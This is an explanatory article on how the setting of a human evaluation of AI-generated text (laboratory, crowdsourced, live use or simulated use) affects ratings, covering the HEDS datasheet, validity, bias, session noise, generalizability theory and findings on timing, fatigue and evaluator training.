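# Laboratory, real-use and simulated settings in human evaluation of AI-generated text

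## What an evaluation setting is and how settings are classified

In human evaluation of generated text, people called evaluators assess what a computer system writes. These systems include chatbots, translation programs, and software that summarises news or turns tables of figures into weather reports. Researchers may record the evaluators' opinions, watch what they do with a text, or measure how well they manage a task with its help. The evaluation setting is the place, situation and working conditions of the evaluation.

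A phone company that wants to know which of two chatbots answers billing questions better could compare them in several settings. It could invite people to a quiet room, seat them at identical computers and have them score saved answers. It could post the same answers on a crowdsourcing site, where strangers score them for a small fee wherever they happen to be. It could put both chatbots on its website and record how customers with real billing problems get on. Or it could give paid testers an invented bill with a mistake in it and ask them to use the chatbots to get it corrected. The company might reach different verdicts about the same chatbots depending on which setting it chose.

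Researchers use human evaluation because automatic scores are a weak substitute. Many of these scores measure how much a text overlaps with a human-written reference text, so a correct but unexpected wording can score badly. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) calls human evaluation the gold standard for judging a system's overall quality. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), a survey of the field, takes the same view.

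### Opinions, effects and comparisons

Most evaluations ask people what they think of a text, such as whether it reads fluently or contradicts the information it is based on. Researchers call this intrinsic evaluation. An extrinsic evaluation measures the text's effect on something outside the system, usually a reader's success at a task. Celikyilmaz and colleagues give two older examples. In 1999, Young had people follow automatically generated instructions and counted their mistakes. In 2003, Reiter and colleagues generated personalised letters urging smokers to stop and reported how many recipients quit. The two kinds of evaluation can disagree, because a smoker could find such a letter clear and well written but keep smoking.

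People can rate the fluency of a sentence almost anywhere, but testing whether a letter changes a habit requires sending it to people who have that habit. Van der Lee and colleagues write that an extrinsic evaluation needs the system's target context of use "or a suitable simulation thereof". This makes extrinsic evaluation slow and expensive, and by 2018 it had become rare. Three of 89 papers from two conferences that year contained one, compared with nearly a quarter of the papers in an earlier survey covering 2005 to 2014. Van der Lee and colleagues suspected that the field had moved towards small sub-tasks, such as choosing how to refer to an object, which have no users whose success could be measured.

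Opinions come in two forms. In an absolute assessment, the evaluator scores one system's output at a time. In a relative assessment, the evaluator sees the outputs of several systems together and ranks them or picks a favourite. Celikyilmaz and colleagues reproduce an example of both, in which the input states that Blue Spice is a coffee shop in the city centre. In the absolute version, evaluators read one sentence generated from this input and rate its informativeness from 1 to 6. In the relative version, they see three sentences side by side. One wrongly describes Blue Spice as a pub, an error that is much easier to spot next to two sentences that describe it correctly.

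Comparison has produced higher agreement between evaluators in some studies. However, a preference doesn't show how good either text is, so the preferred text may still be poor. The number of pairings also grows quickly if every system is compared with every other, from 10 for five systems to 45 for ten. To reduce these problems, researchers can ask how much better the preferred text is, which recovers some information about the size of the difference, or ask only for the best and worst of a set, so that evaluators don't have to rank a long list.

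None of these choices determines the setting. The phone company could collect ratings or preferences in its quiet room, on the crowdsourcing site or at the end of a live chat.

### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

For a long time researchers described settings loosely or left them out. Of the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues examined, only 55% gave the number of participants, and only 12.5% reported design details such as the order in which evaluators saw the texts. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) was created to address this problem. It is a long form on which researchers record how they ran one human evaluation, including which systems they tested, who the evaluators were, what they saw and what they had to do. The questions are multiple-choice where possible and have text boxes elsewhere. Researchers can complete the form beforehand to register a plan or afterwards to report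 what happened, and others have used completed forms when repeating a study. In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledged that completing the form takes substantial effort.

Belz and Thomson (2024) released the current version, *HEDS 3.0*, in December 2024 and published it at a workshop in Vienna the following July (Belz and Thomson, 2025). In Question 3.3.7, researchers must select exactly one of eight options to describe the conditions in which evaluators work. One option is for evaluators who receive the materials and choose where to work. Six more cover three situations: a laboratory, real life, and a situation outside the laboratory designed to resemble real life. Each situation has two options, depending on whether the researchers keep conditions the same for every evaluator. The last option is "other", with a free-text box.

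Belz and Thomson define a real-life situation as one that would occur whether or not anyone was evaluating, such as the use of a dialogue system in a website's live chat. Their example of a designed situation is a test of a navigation system in which the researchers, not the user, pick the destination. The table builds on both examples and adds the Alexa Prize, which Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe as a competition in which real users talked to working systems and gave feedback over several months. The remaining examples are invented.

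| Situation | Same conditions for every evaluator? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place of own choosing | No separate options | People score saved chatbot answers online, from wherever they happen to be |
| Laboratory | Yes | People score the answers in one quiet room, on the same type of computer |
| Laboratory | No | People come to the laboratory but bring their own laptops, and some share a noisy room |
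| Real life | Yes | Visitors use a chatbot in a website's live chat, with the same chat window and the same closing question for all |
| Real life | No | Alexa Prize users talk to a system on their own devices, for their own reasons |
| Designed to resemble real life | Yes | Testers drive to a destination the researchers chose, in the same car and with the same device |
| Designed to resemble real life | No | Testers drive to that destination in their own cars, with their own phones |
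| Other | Free text | Nurses score printed reports in a hospital meeting room that their manager booked |

Each form covers one setting. Belz and Thomson define an experiment as a set of assessments that researchers collect at the same time and with the same design, so Question 3.3.7 can have only one answer per experiment. If the phone company tested its chatbots both in the quiet room and on its website, it would have run two experiments and need a form for each.

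Question 3.3.7 also leaves out much of what "setting" ordinarily means. Separate questions cover recruitment, payment, training, the interface, and how freely evaluators can choose when and how fast to work. Someone rating texts at home, for example, may still face a time limit on each item or have to finish in one sitting.

### Control is separate from place

The form rightly separates whether a setting is a laboratory or real life from whether it is controlled. Researchers can fix conditions in a laboratory, but they may choose not to. They have much less control in a live service, though they still have some. The phone company, for example, can decide which version of the chatbot runs, what the chat window looks like and when the rating question appears, but it can't control what device a customer uses or where they use it.

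In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, Shimorina and Belz (2021) gave some guidance on how similar laboratory conditions must be to count as identical. They meant the same quietness, the same type of computer and the same room, but not the same time of day or temperature, and they admitted that the line is difficult to draw. Version 3.0 dropped this explanation, so researchers now have to draw the line themselves. This is awkward for live evaluation. Belz and Thomson put their live-chat example in the text of the "controlled" option, yet website visitors never share a room and seldom share a type of computer. Two teams could therefore run identical live studies and tick different boxes, because one considered the chat interface and the other considered the visitors' surroundings.

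Question 3.3.8, a free-text question, can partly fix this. In version 3.0, researchers describe how any conditions they did not hold constant can vary between evaluators. The 2021 wording exempted researchers whose evaluators worked at a place of their own choosing, even though researchers know little about where such evaluators are. Completed forms with the older wording show the effect. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether pairs of sentences preserve the same legal meaning, the researchers ticked "place of their own choosing" and answered the question about variation with "N/A". This followed the instructions but told readers nothing about the conditions. The form for *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of test sentences in Quebec French, has the same box ticked. Belz and Thomson describe most of their changes since the previous version as rewording, but the new wording of this question removes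 the exemption.

Some evaluations fit two categories. Suppose the phone company recruits people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where workers do small online tasks for pay, and asks each worker to sort out the invented bill with the chatbot. The workers can do this at home or anywhere else, which fits "place of own choosing". They are also acting out a customer's problem that the researchers supplied, which fits "designed to resemble real life". Both labels can apply because the first describes where people are and the second describes what they are doing there, but the form allows only one tick. This overlap is not unusual, since Celikyilmaz and colleagues found in 2020 that crowdsourcing was the most common way of having people evaluate dialogue systems. The most informative answer is probably the designed situation without controlled conditions, because ticking "place of own choosing"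 would hide that nobody in the study had a real bill to dispute. The workers' freedom to choose a place can then be explained under Question 3.3.8.

### Internal, external and ecological validity

The setting of a study can affect its internal and external validity. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* gives the classic account of both terms, written for experiments in education. Internal validity concerns whether the thing under test caused the difference observed in a particular experiment. If one chatbot scores higher than another, for example, the reason may be the chatbot itself or that its evaluators sat in a quieter room. External validity concerns how far the result carries over to other people, settings, versions of the treatment and ways of measuring.

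Researchers can protect internal validity by holding conditions the same or by using random assignment. The phone company could randomly assign each website visitor to one of the two chatbots. Visitors would still differ in their devices, moods and problems, but with enough of them the two groups would be similar on average. Campbell and Stanley treat random assignment as the all-purpose method for making groups equal before an experiment begins, within known statistical limits. Question 3.3.7 has no option for random assignment because its options concern whether conditions are the same across evaluators. A live study may therefore support a sound comparison between systems even if its conditions are not "controlled" in the datasheet's sense.

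Ecological validity is the extent to which behaviour and results in a study match those in real use. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it differently, to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object in the world that the cue indicates. Later writers applied it to stimuli, tasks, places, results and whole theories, often without defining it. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". For the phone company, that context might be customers disputing a charge on a mobile phone.

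A setting can also be realistic in some respects but not others. Holleman and colleagues discuss a scheme that separates the material people see, the task they perform and the surroundings they perform it in, though they doubt that one can simply add these up into a score. For example, an evaluator might read genuine customer conversations, which are realistic material, but rate them from 1 to 6, which customers don't normally do. The material itself may be only partly realistic. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) distinguishes realistic content from realistic style. A test message may describe an ordinary billing problem in words that an annoyed customer would be unlikely to use.

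More control tends to mean less realism. Campbell and Stanley describe internal and external validity as "frequently at odds", because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. A slide from NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts observing people in their natural circumstances with running a tightly controlled experiment. Observation is good for learning what happens, often with surprises, and the findings transfer readily to similar situations, but it is harder to work out why something happened or what would have happened otherwise. A controlled experiment gives better evidence about causes, but its findings are harder to generalise. In the quiet room, the phone company can rule out noise, screen size and hurry as explanations for a difference between its chatbots, but noise, small screens and hurry are part of how its customers use a chatbot.

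The company may not be able to choose freely between the two. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* treats data sampled directly from the intended users as the best basis for an evaluation, but notes that such data may represent small subgroups poorly and are generally difficult to get before a system is in use. The company has no live users to observe until it puts a chatbot on its website.

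## How uncontrolled conditions become bias or noise

Whichever setting the phone company chooses, some conditions will differ from one rating to the next. Some people rate more harshly than others, some sessions start late, and outside the laboratory the devices and surroundings vary too. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) says that human evaluations of generated text have high variance and, because researchers document them too thinly, rarely produce results that others can replicate. Variation does not always do harm. A noisy room may leave a comparison of two chatbots unaffected, or it may make the worse one look better, depending mostly on how the noisy sessions are divided between the two.

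### The parts of a rating

A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

*rating = overall mean + system effect + setting effect + system-by-setting interaction + evaluator effect + session effect + residual*

The overall mean is the average rating across all systems and settings, and every other term is a deviation from it. The system effect is how far one system's ratings are above or below that mean on average, which is usually what researchers want to know. The setting effect is how much more generously or harshly people rate everything in a given setting. This term can also represent a single condition that varies within a setting, such as whether the evaluator uses a desktop computer or a phone.

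The system-by-setting interaction is how much a setting raises or lowers one system's ratings beyond its general effect on all systems. For example, a small screen might lower the ratings of a chatbot that writes long answers but not those of another chatbot. The evaluator effect is a person's general leniency. The session effect is a shift in all the ratings from one sitting, which might happen if the supervisor explained the task badly. The residual covers everything else, including accidental errors and the evaluator's reaction to a particular text.

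In an invented example, the overall mean rating is 3.4. Chatbot A is better than average (+0.2) and people in the quiet room are generous (+0.3), but the quiet room suits A slightly less than it suits other chatbots (−0.1). The evaluator is lenient (+0.5), the session began late (−0.2) and the residual is −0.1, which gives a rating of 4.0. The company sees only the 4.0 and has to work out from many such ratings how much of it is due to the chatbot.

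### A shift that all systems share

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chatbot A averages 3.6 and chatbot B 3.4 in a noisy room, and that people in a quiet room rate both chatbots 0.3 points higher. The quiet-room averages are then 3.9 and 3.7. The gap is 0.2 in both rooms because the change of setting shifts both averages equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shift, however large it is.

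The shift does matter to anyone who reads the scores as absolute. If the company required an average of at least 3.8 for launch, A would pass in the quiet room and fail in the noisy one. The shift also matters when the two scores come from different studies. If the company tested A in the noisy room and compared its 3.6 with a published score of 3.7 for B from a quiet room, it would pick the wrong chatbot.

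The limits of a rating scale can also make a shift in scores unequal across systems. If a setting leads raters to score 0.3 points higher on a scale that ends at 5, a chatbot that averages 4.2 can gain the full amount, but one that averages 4.9 can gain at most 0.1. The setting then narrows the gap between the two chatbots, so part of what looked like a uniform effect of the setting is an interaction between setting and system.

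### An uneven mix of conditions

Now suppose the company posts the answers online. The true gap between A and B is 0.2, and people at desktop computers score everything 0.3 higher than people on phones. The company happens to collect most of A's ratings on weekdays, when people are at their desks, and most of B's at the weekend. As a result, 80% of A's ratings but only 30% of B's come from desktops. In this illustration the apparent gap is:

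*true gap + desktop effect × (A's desktop share − B's desktop share) = 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.35*

The extra 0.15 is bias. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would leave the estimate at 0.35 and only make the company more confident in it. Bias can also favor B. If all of A's ratings came from phones and all of B's from desktops, the apparent gap would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and B would appear better even though it is worse.

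The evaluators may differ from one system to another. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that if nobody controls who rates what, an especially lenient rater may receive most of one system's output and raise its score.

A company that recorded each evaluator's device could compare A with B separately among desktop and phone users, and find a gap of 0.2 in each group. Reweighting and mixed models build on the same idea, and all of these methods can adjust only for conditions that were recorded.

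### Ratings from the same session

Even when a condition favours neither system, it can make the results less precise than they look. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each chatbot gets 20 separate sessions, each with one evaluator who gives 10 ratings. Session averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, which includes differences in evaluators' leniency. Ratings within a session have a standard deviation of 1.0 around that session's average.

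The company has 200 ratings of each chatbot. If it treats them as independent, it divides the total variance by 200 and takes the square root: √((0.5² + 1.0²) / 200) ≈ 0.08. This is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the one that endless repetition would give. But ten ratings from a bad session are all too low together, so the session part averages out over only 20 sessions:

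*√(0.5² / 20 + 1.0² / 200) = √(0.0125 + 0.005) ≈ 0.13*

The naive standard error of the gap between the two chatbots is 0.11, and the correct one is 0.19. An observed gap of 0.25 is more than twice the naive standard error, so researchers would normally report it as statistically significant, but it is only 1.3 times the correct one.

Lengthening each session from 10 ratings to 100 would give the company 2,000 ratings per chatbot, but would reduce the standard error of each average only from 0.13 to 0.11. Splitting the original 200 ratings into 40 sessions of five would reduce it slightly more.

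Calculations that treat judgements as independent leave out the bias that can arise when one person makes many of them. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, simulated people choosing between the outputs of two systems until one system was almost certainly better. In their easiest condition, this took an average of 344 judgements when one worker made them all and 338 when a different worker made each one. However, the simulated workers differed only in how well they could spot the better text, and no judgement affected the next. A real person making all 344 judgements may favour one system's style throughout.

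### Random assignment, blocking and crossing

Randomly assigning evaluators to chatbots makes the mix of devices more even. If each chatbot gets 200 ratings and half of all evaluators use desktops, the chatbots' desktop shares would typically differ by about five percentage points, which shifts the rating gap by 0.015 instead of 0.15. The remaining error has no fixed direction and shrinks as ratings accumulate, so random assignment turns bias into noise, even for conditions that nobody thought to record. But if the company assigns whole sessions to one chatbot or the other, the session noise is as large as before.

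Blocking removes that noise by grouping the ratings that share a condition and including every system in each group in equal proportion. The company could keep its 40 evaluators but have each one rate five answers from A and five from B. A strict evaluator or a late start would then lower both averages equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The standard error of that difference would fall from 0.19 to 0.10 with the same number of ratings.

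In a crossed design, every evaluator rates every system, ideally on the same inputs. Riley and colleagues tested how much this matters in machine translation. They used ratings from professional translators who had marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. The same three translators had rated every system's version of a given document. Riley and colleagues drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked how often all the significant differences in one study pointed the same way in another. For German, this was about twice as likely when one rater got all the systems' versions of a document as when assignment was unrestricted. Giving each rater the same number of outputs per system, but from different documents, helped less in most cases. It balances a rater's general leniency but not, for example, a rater's strictness about one subject.

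*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), another study of translation, recommends using the same sentences and, where possible, the same raters for all systems. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows Riley and colleagues' plan by having the same three annotators rate every system's translation of a document. Someone who has just read system A's answer may judge system B's differently, so researchers using this plan also need to vary the order. The plan is hard to use in live evaluation because a customer with one billing problem normally takes it to only one chatbot. Random assignment is then the main protection.

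When every annotator rates every system, differences in how strictly they mark cancel out, but an annotator's preference for one system over another does not. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found how much such preferences can matter when they re-examined their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models had summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three annotators had rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but these differences alone could not distort the ranking because each annotator had rated all eight models on the same sentences.

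A conventional test of whether the three annotators' average ratings would hold for other sentences found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat tested whether the differences would hold with other annotators, none were significant. The annotators' disagreements about the models were larger than the differences between the models. One annotator gave higher marks to longer strings of emojis, while another did not. Removing a single annotator changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one model came first with one pair of annotators and last with another. Three people are too few to show that the models are equally good, but the original leaderboard did depend heavily on who the annotators were.

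### When a setting reverses the ranking

A setting can bias a comparison towards one system, much as an annotator can. Let *D* be the difference between the system effects of A and B, averaged over all settings, and let *I* be the difference between their interaction terms in one setting. A's lead over B in that setting is *D + I*. The general setting effect is the same for both systems, so it cancels and can't change the ranking. The interaction reverses the ranking when *I* has the opposite sign to *D* and is larger in size.

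Suppose that *D* is 0.2 and the two settings are the quiet room and the live website. A writes long, careful answers, which people in the quiet room read to the end but customers on their phones do not. If *I* is +0.3 in the quiet room and −0.3 on the website, A leads by 0.5 in the room and trails by 0.1 on the website. If *I* were only +0.1 and −0.1, A would lead by 0.3 in the room and 0.1 on the website, and the company would make the same decision in either place. The closer the two systems are overall, the smaller the interaction needed to reverse the result. These figures are invented, but researchers have observed a reversal between recruited testers and people who needed the service.

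Perhaps more often, an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013) randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters in Florida to a laboratory or a field experiment on the same newspaper stories. Some of those who came to the laboratory read the stories on a screen and then answered questions about them. In the field, some households received a free Sunday paper, and a questionnaire came by post. The stories had significantly larger effects in the laboratory, but several conditions differed at once. People there had the stories put in front of them, knew they were in a study and answered within minutes. The difference in effects was smaller when the delays before answering were more similar.

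A study run in only one setting can't detect such an interaction. Suppose the company observes a lead of 0.5 in the quiet room. That could be a true advantage of 0.5 with no interaction, an advantage of 0.2 with 0.3 added by the room, or even a disadvantage of 0.1 with 0.6 added by the room. Random assignment, blocking and crossing make the 0.5 a more trustworthy estimate of the lead in the quiet room, but they can't separate the true difference between the chatbots from the room's effect on it. To do that, the company needs ratings of both chatbots in at least one more setting.

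### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers faced the same problem with exams, where a student's mark depends on the essay question and the examiner as well as the student. They developed generalizability theory, a statistical framework for estimating how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the defining account in 1972.

In generalizability theory, the objects of measurement are the things to be told apart, such as students in an exam. In a chatbot evaluation, they would be the systems. A facet is a set of similar conditions, such as the raters or the essay questions. Researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate the variance from each facet and each interaction. They then use these estimates in a decision study to work out how many raters or questions a future test needs. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional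 Module on Generalizability Theory*, illustrates both steps with invented essay scores, where each student answers three questions and two raters mark every answer.

| Source of variation | Variance of a single score | Variance of the average | Error when comparing students? | Error in absolute scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.25 | No | No |
| Questions | 0.06 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
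| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Student-by-question interaction | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Student-by-rater interaction | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Question-by-rater interaction | 0.00 | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

Averaging divides the variance of each source of error by the number of questions, the number of raters or the product of the two. A hard question lowers every student's mark, so it adds error to absolute scores but not to comparisons between students. A room where raters score every chatbot generously has the same effect. The error variance is 0.09 for comparisons and 0.12 for absolute scores. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between students, here 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. Adding questions would raise it faster than adding raters, because the students'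 ranking varies more with the question than with the rater.

Researchers also have to decide whether a facet is fixed or random. In *Beyond classical metrics* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who record physiological signals, Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues define a facet as fixed if the conclusions concern only the conditions in the study, and random if those conditions stand for a larger set. The phone company could treat its website as fixed, since that is where it will use the chatbot. It would need to treat the three people who rated the answers as random, because it wants to please customers in general.

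This choice explains the two results that Sadab and Sakhawat got from the same ratings. They treated the annotators as random and calculated a coefficient of 0.34, far below the usual target of 0.8. With 290 sentences, they would need 27 annotators to reach 0.8, and with three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough. The figure of 27 is a rough estimate because it is based on only three people, so it is better taken to mean that they would need many more annotators.

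Riley and colleagues found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. They drew on pools of six or seven professional translators in both cases, so the extra documents did not mean fewer people. Their finding is compatible with the preceding advice if researchers spread a large set of texts over a large set of evaluators.

Accounting for differences between raters can also reveal useful information in ratings that look unreliable. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports crowdworkers' ratings of dialogues in which a system recommends products or films to a user. When the analysis treated differences between raters as random error, a single rating had zero reliability on most of the qualities rated. Once the model included each rater's leniency, consistent differences between the dialogues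 appeared.

When a measurement is taken can affect the score more than who rates it. In *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention*, two raters scored how faithfully 20 participants carried out a programme, on two occasions. About 42% of the error in absolute scores came from changes in the participants' ranking between occasions, and another 12% came from changes in the average. Differences in the raters' strictness contributed less than 1%. Measuring on more occasions would therefore have made those scores more dependable, but adding raters would have made little difference.

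Generalizability theory can't estimate an interaction from a single condition either. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". If all students answer the same essay question, nobody can separate general writing skill from skill at that question, and the usual calculation counts both as general writing skill. With one question, two raters and the variances in the table, that calculation gives a coefficient of 0.83, but the correct figure for essays in general is 0.52. A setting is like the essay question, so a study in a single setting will tend to look more reliable as a guide to other settings than it is.

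Brennan adds that larger samples and repetition do not remove the problem if every study has the same flaw. Many studies with a different single question each would still mix the two kinds of skill. A small supplementary study can help if the same students answer at least two questions. For the phone company, that might mean a short trial of both chatbots on the website alongside a large study in the quiet room.

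### Separating people from place

When researchers compare laboratory and online testing, the participants usually differ along with the setting. University laboratories mostly test students, while crowdsourcing sites supply workers of many ages and backgrounds. In *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance*, the laboratory group consisted mainly of young female undergraduates, and the online group was much more varied. The online group responded about 25 milliseconds more slowly. The researchers suggested possible reasons, including lower effort, distractions and differences in equipment, but they could not tell from the comparison alone which was right.

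Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023), in *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, tried to separate the two influences with a memory task. They tested psychology students in a laboratory and three groups online: other students from the same university, people from Mechanical Turk, and people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They measured the share of people whose data passed every quality check, such as plausible response times and signs that they had followed the instructions.

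| Group | Place | Number of people | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Laboratory | 40 | 87.6% |
| Students | Online | 215 | 72.6% |
| Prolific participants | Online | 300 | 71.3% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Online | 196 | 34.7% |

A study that compared only laboratory students with Mechanical Turk workers would have found a difference of 53 percentage points and might have attributed it all to the online setting. Moving students online accounts for about 15 points, and switching from students to Mechanical Turk workers accounts for the other 38. The 15-point estimate is uncertain because the laboratory group was small. The two student groups also differed in that only the laboratory students were offered money. The task tested memory, so the results don't show how well people would rate text.

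Randomly assigning people to settings gives clearer evidence of the setting's effect. Clifford and Jerit (2014), in *Is There a Cost to Convenience?*, had 435 students sign up for what the students believed was a laboratory study, then randomly assigned some of them to complete the questionnaire online instead. The two groups did about equally well on most attention checks, but 21% of the online group reported using a phone during the study, compared with 9% of the laboratory group. The online group also scored higher on political knowledge, probably because some of them looked up the answers. The groups may still have differed in other ways, since 88% of those assigned to the online version completed it and only 77% of those assigned to the laboratory did. Clifford and Jerit found almost no differences in the characteristics they checked, such as grades and interest in politics.

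The phone company could use this design to compare ratings made in its quiet room with ratings made at home. It could not compare either with live use this way, because it cannot randomly give people a genuine billing problem. Recruiting testers from its own customers would make the groups more alike in age, experience and the phones they own, but only the live users could lose money if the chatbot answered wrongly.

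## Time, interface, instructions and other conditions that change ratings

To measure the effect of one working condition, researchers would ideally change only that condition, randomly assign evaluators to its versions and test several systems. Few experiments on generated text do all three. In many, the evaluators changed along with the condition. Others tested a single system, so they can't show whether the condition would change how systems rank.

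### Day and hour

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate 200 short stories that Reddit users had written from prompts. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers ran this same task on three weekdays. In a separate run, workers rated stories that GPT-2, an early language model, had written from the same prompts.

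| Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Human, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Human, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |

How the human stories compare with GPT-2's depends on which day's ratings of the human stories are used. On relevance, the human stories score 0.27 higher on day 1 but only 0.02 higher on day 3. On likability, they score 0.31 higher on day 2 but 0.05 lower on day 1. Three English teachers who rated both sets scored the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar.

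The differences between days may have had little to do with the day itself. Nobody could take part twice, so each day had new workers, and the researchers did not assign them to days at random. Many workers hardly read the stories. Across the experiments, an average of 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. Removing such workers from day 2 raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, a bigger change than any difference in coherence between days. A few more careless workers on one day could therefore explain the results.

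The differences between days had no consistent direction, since day 2 had the lowest grammar scores and the highest likability scores. Over many days, these differences would mostly average out. But if researchers test each system on a different day, they can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the systems or the days.

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) found more stable results in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, which describes a service that sends systems' outputs to crowdworkers and publishes rankings. To choose its design, they had workers rate one system's answers to 360 school science questions on three weekdays, and the averages changed little. People may disagree less about a science answer than about whether a story is enjoyable. Both teams always started at about the same time on a weekday morning, so neither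 tested the effect of weekends or time of day.

Ratings can also change as a text gets older. On the social network X, users write and rate Community Notes, which add context to other people's posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), ratings of human-written notes became less positive as the notes aged. The decline was about half as steep for notes written by language models, so the gap between the two kinds of note depended on when users rated them. However, users chose when to rate, so late raters may have differed from early ones.

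### Fatigue and time limits

Evaluators may become less careful over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

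Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the drop in agreement. The later batches coincided with deadlines and the end of term, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The early batches were also labelled closest together, so the effects of fatigue and scheduling can't be separated. Working faster does not seem to have caused the drop, because the students sped up most while agreement was still high. People wrote the tweets, so there were no systems to rank.

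Researchers sometimes monitor raters' fatigue without testing its effect. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories while the researchers logged their times. One person worked unusually fast but at a steady pace, and the researchers kept those ratings. A steady pace is weak evidence of attention, since someone can skim from start to finish. Leaving those ratings out changed the share of comparisons won by the reasoning models by about 2 to 4 percentage points, which is small unless the systems are nearly tied.

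Ratings can change as evaluators get used to the scale. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use it, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two. The teachers also rated all the human stories a week before the GPT-2 stories, so any effect of practice could be mistaken for a difference between the two sets. Giving each evaluator the texts in random order would spread the effects of practice and fatigue across the systems.

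The closest evidence on time limits comes from research on how people apply rules, not how they rate generated text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's literal wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. The people who waited also had to justify their answers in writing, which may have contributed to the difference. A time limit might similarly lead someone checking a chatbot's answer against a company's refund policy to rely less on the policy's literal wording, but this experiment did not test that.

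### Instructions and training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether a few minutes of training would help people recognise machine-written text. Mechanical Turk workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and decided whether a person or GPT-3 had written each one. There were 130 workers for each combination of training and passage type.

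| Training | What the workers received | Pay | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic instructions | $1.25 | 50% |
| Instructions | Advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style | $1.25 | 52% |
| Examples | Three practice passages, with answers and explanations | $1.75 | 55% |
| Comparison | Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text | $2.25 | 53% |

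Guessing would give 50%. Only the training with examples produced a significant improvement, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The researchers tested the trained workers in later runs instead of assigning workers to training at random, and they paid more for the longer versions, so the 5-point gain may not be entirely due to the examples.

The examples did change what workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%. Workers also became more suspicious, judging 54% of the stories to be human after seeing examples, compared with 62% without training. Training can therefore shift answers in one direction as well as make them more accurate. Clark and colleagues tested training only with GPT-3, so they could not tell whether it would change a ranking of models. Current models write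 much better than GPT-3, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest.

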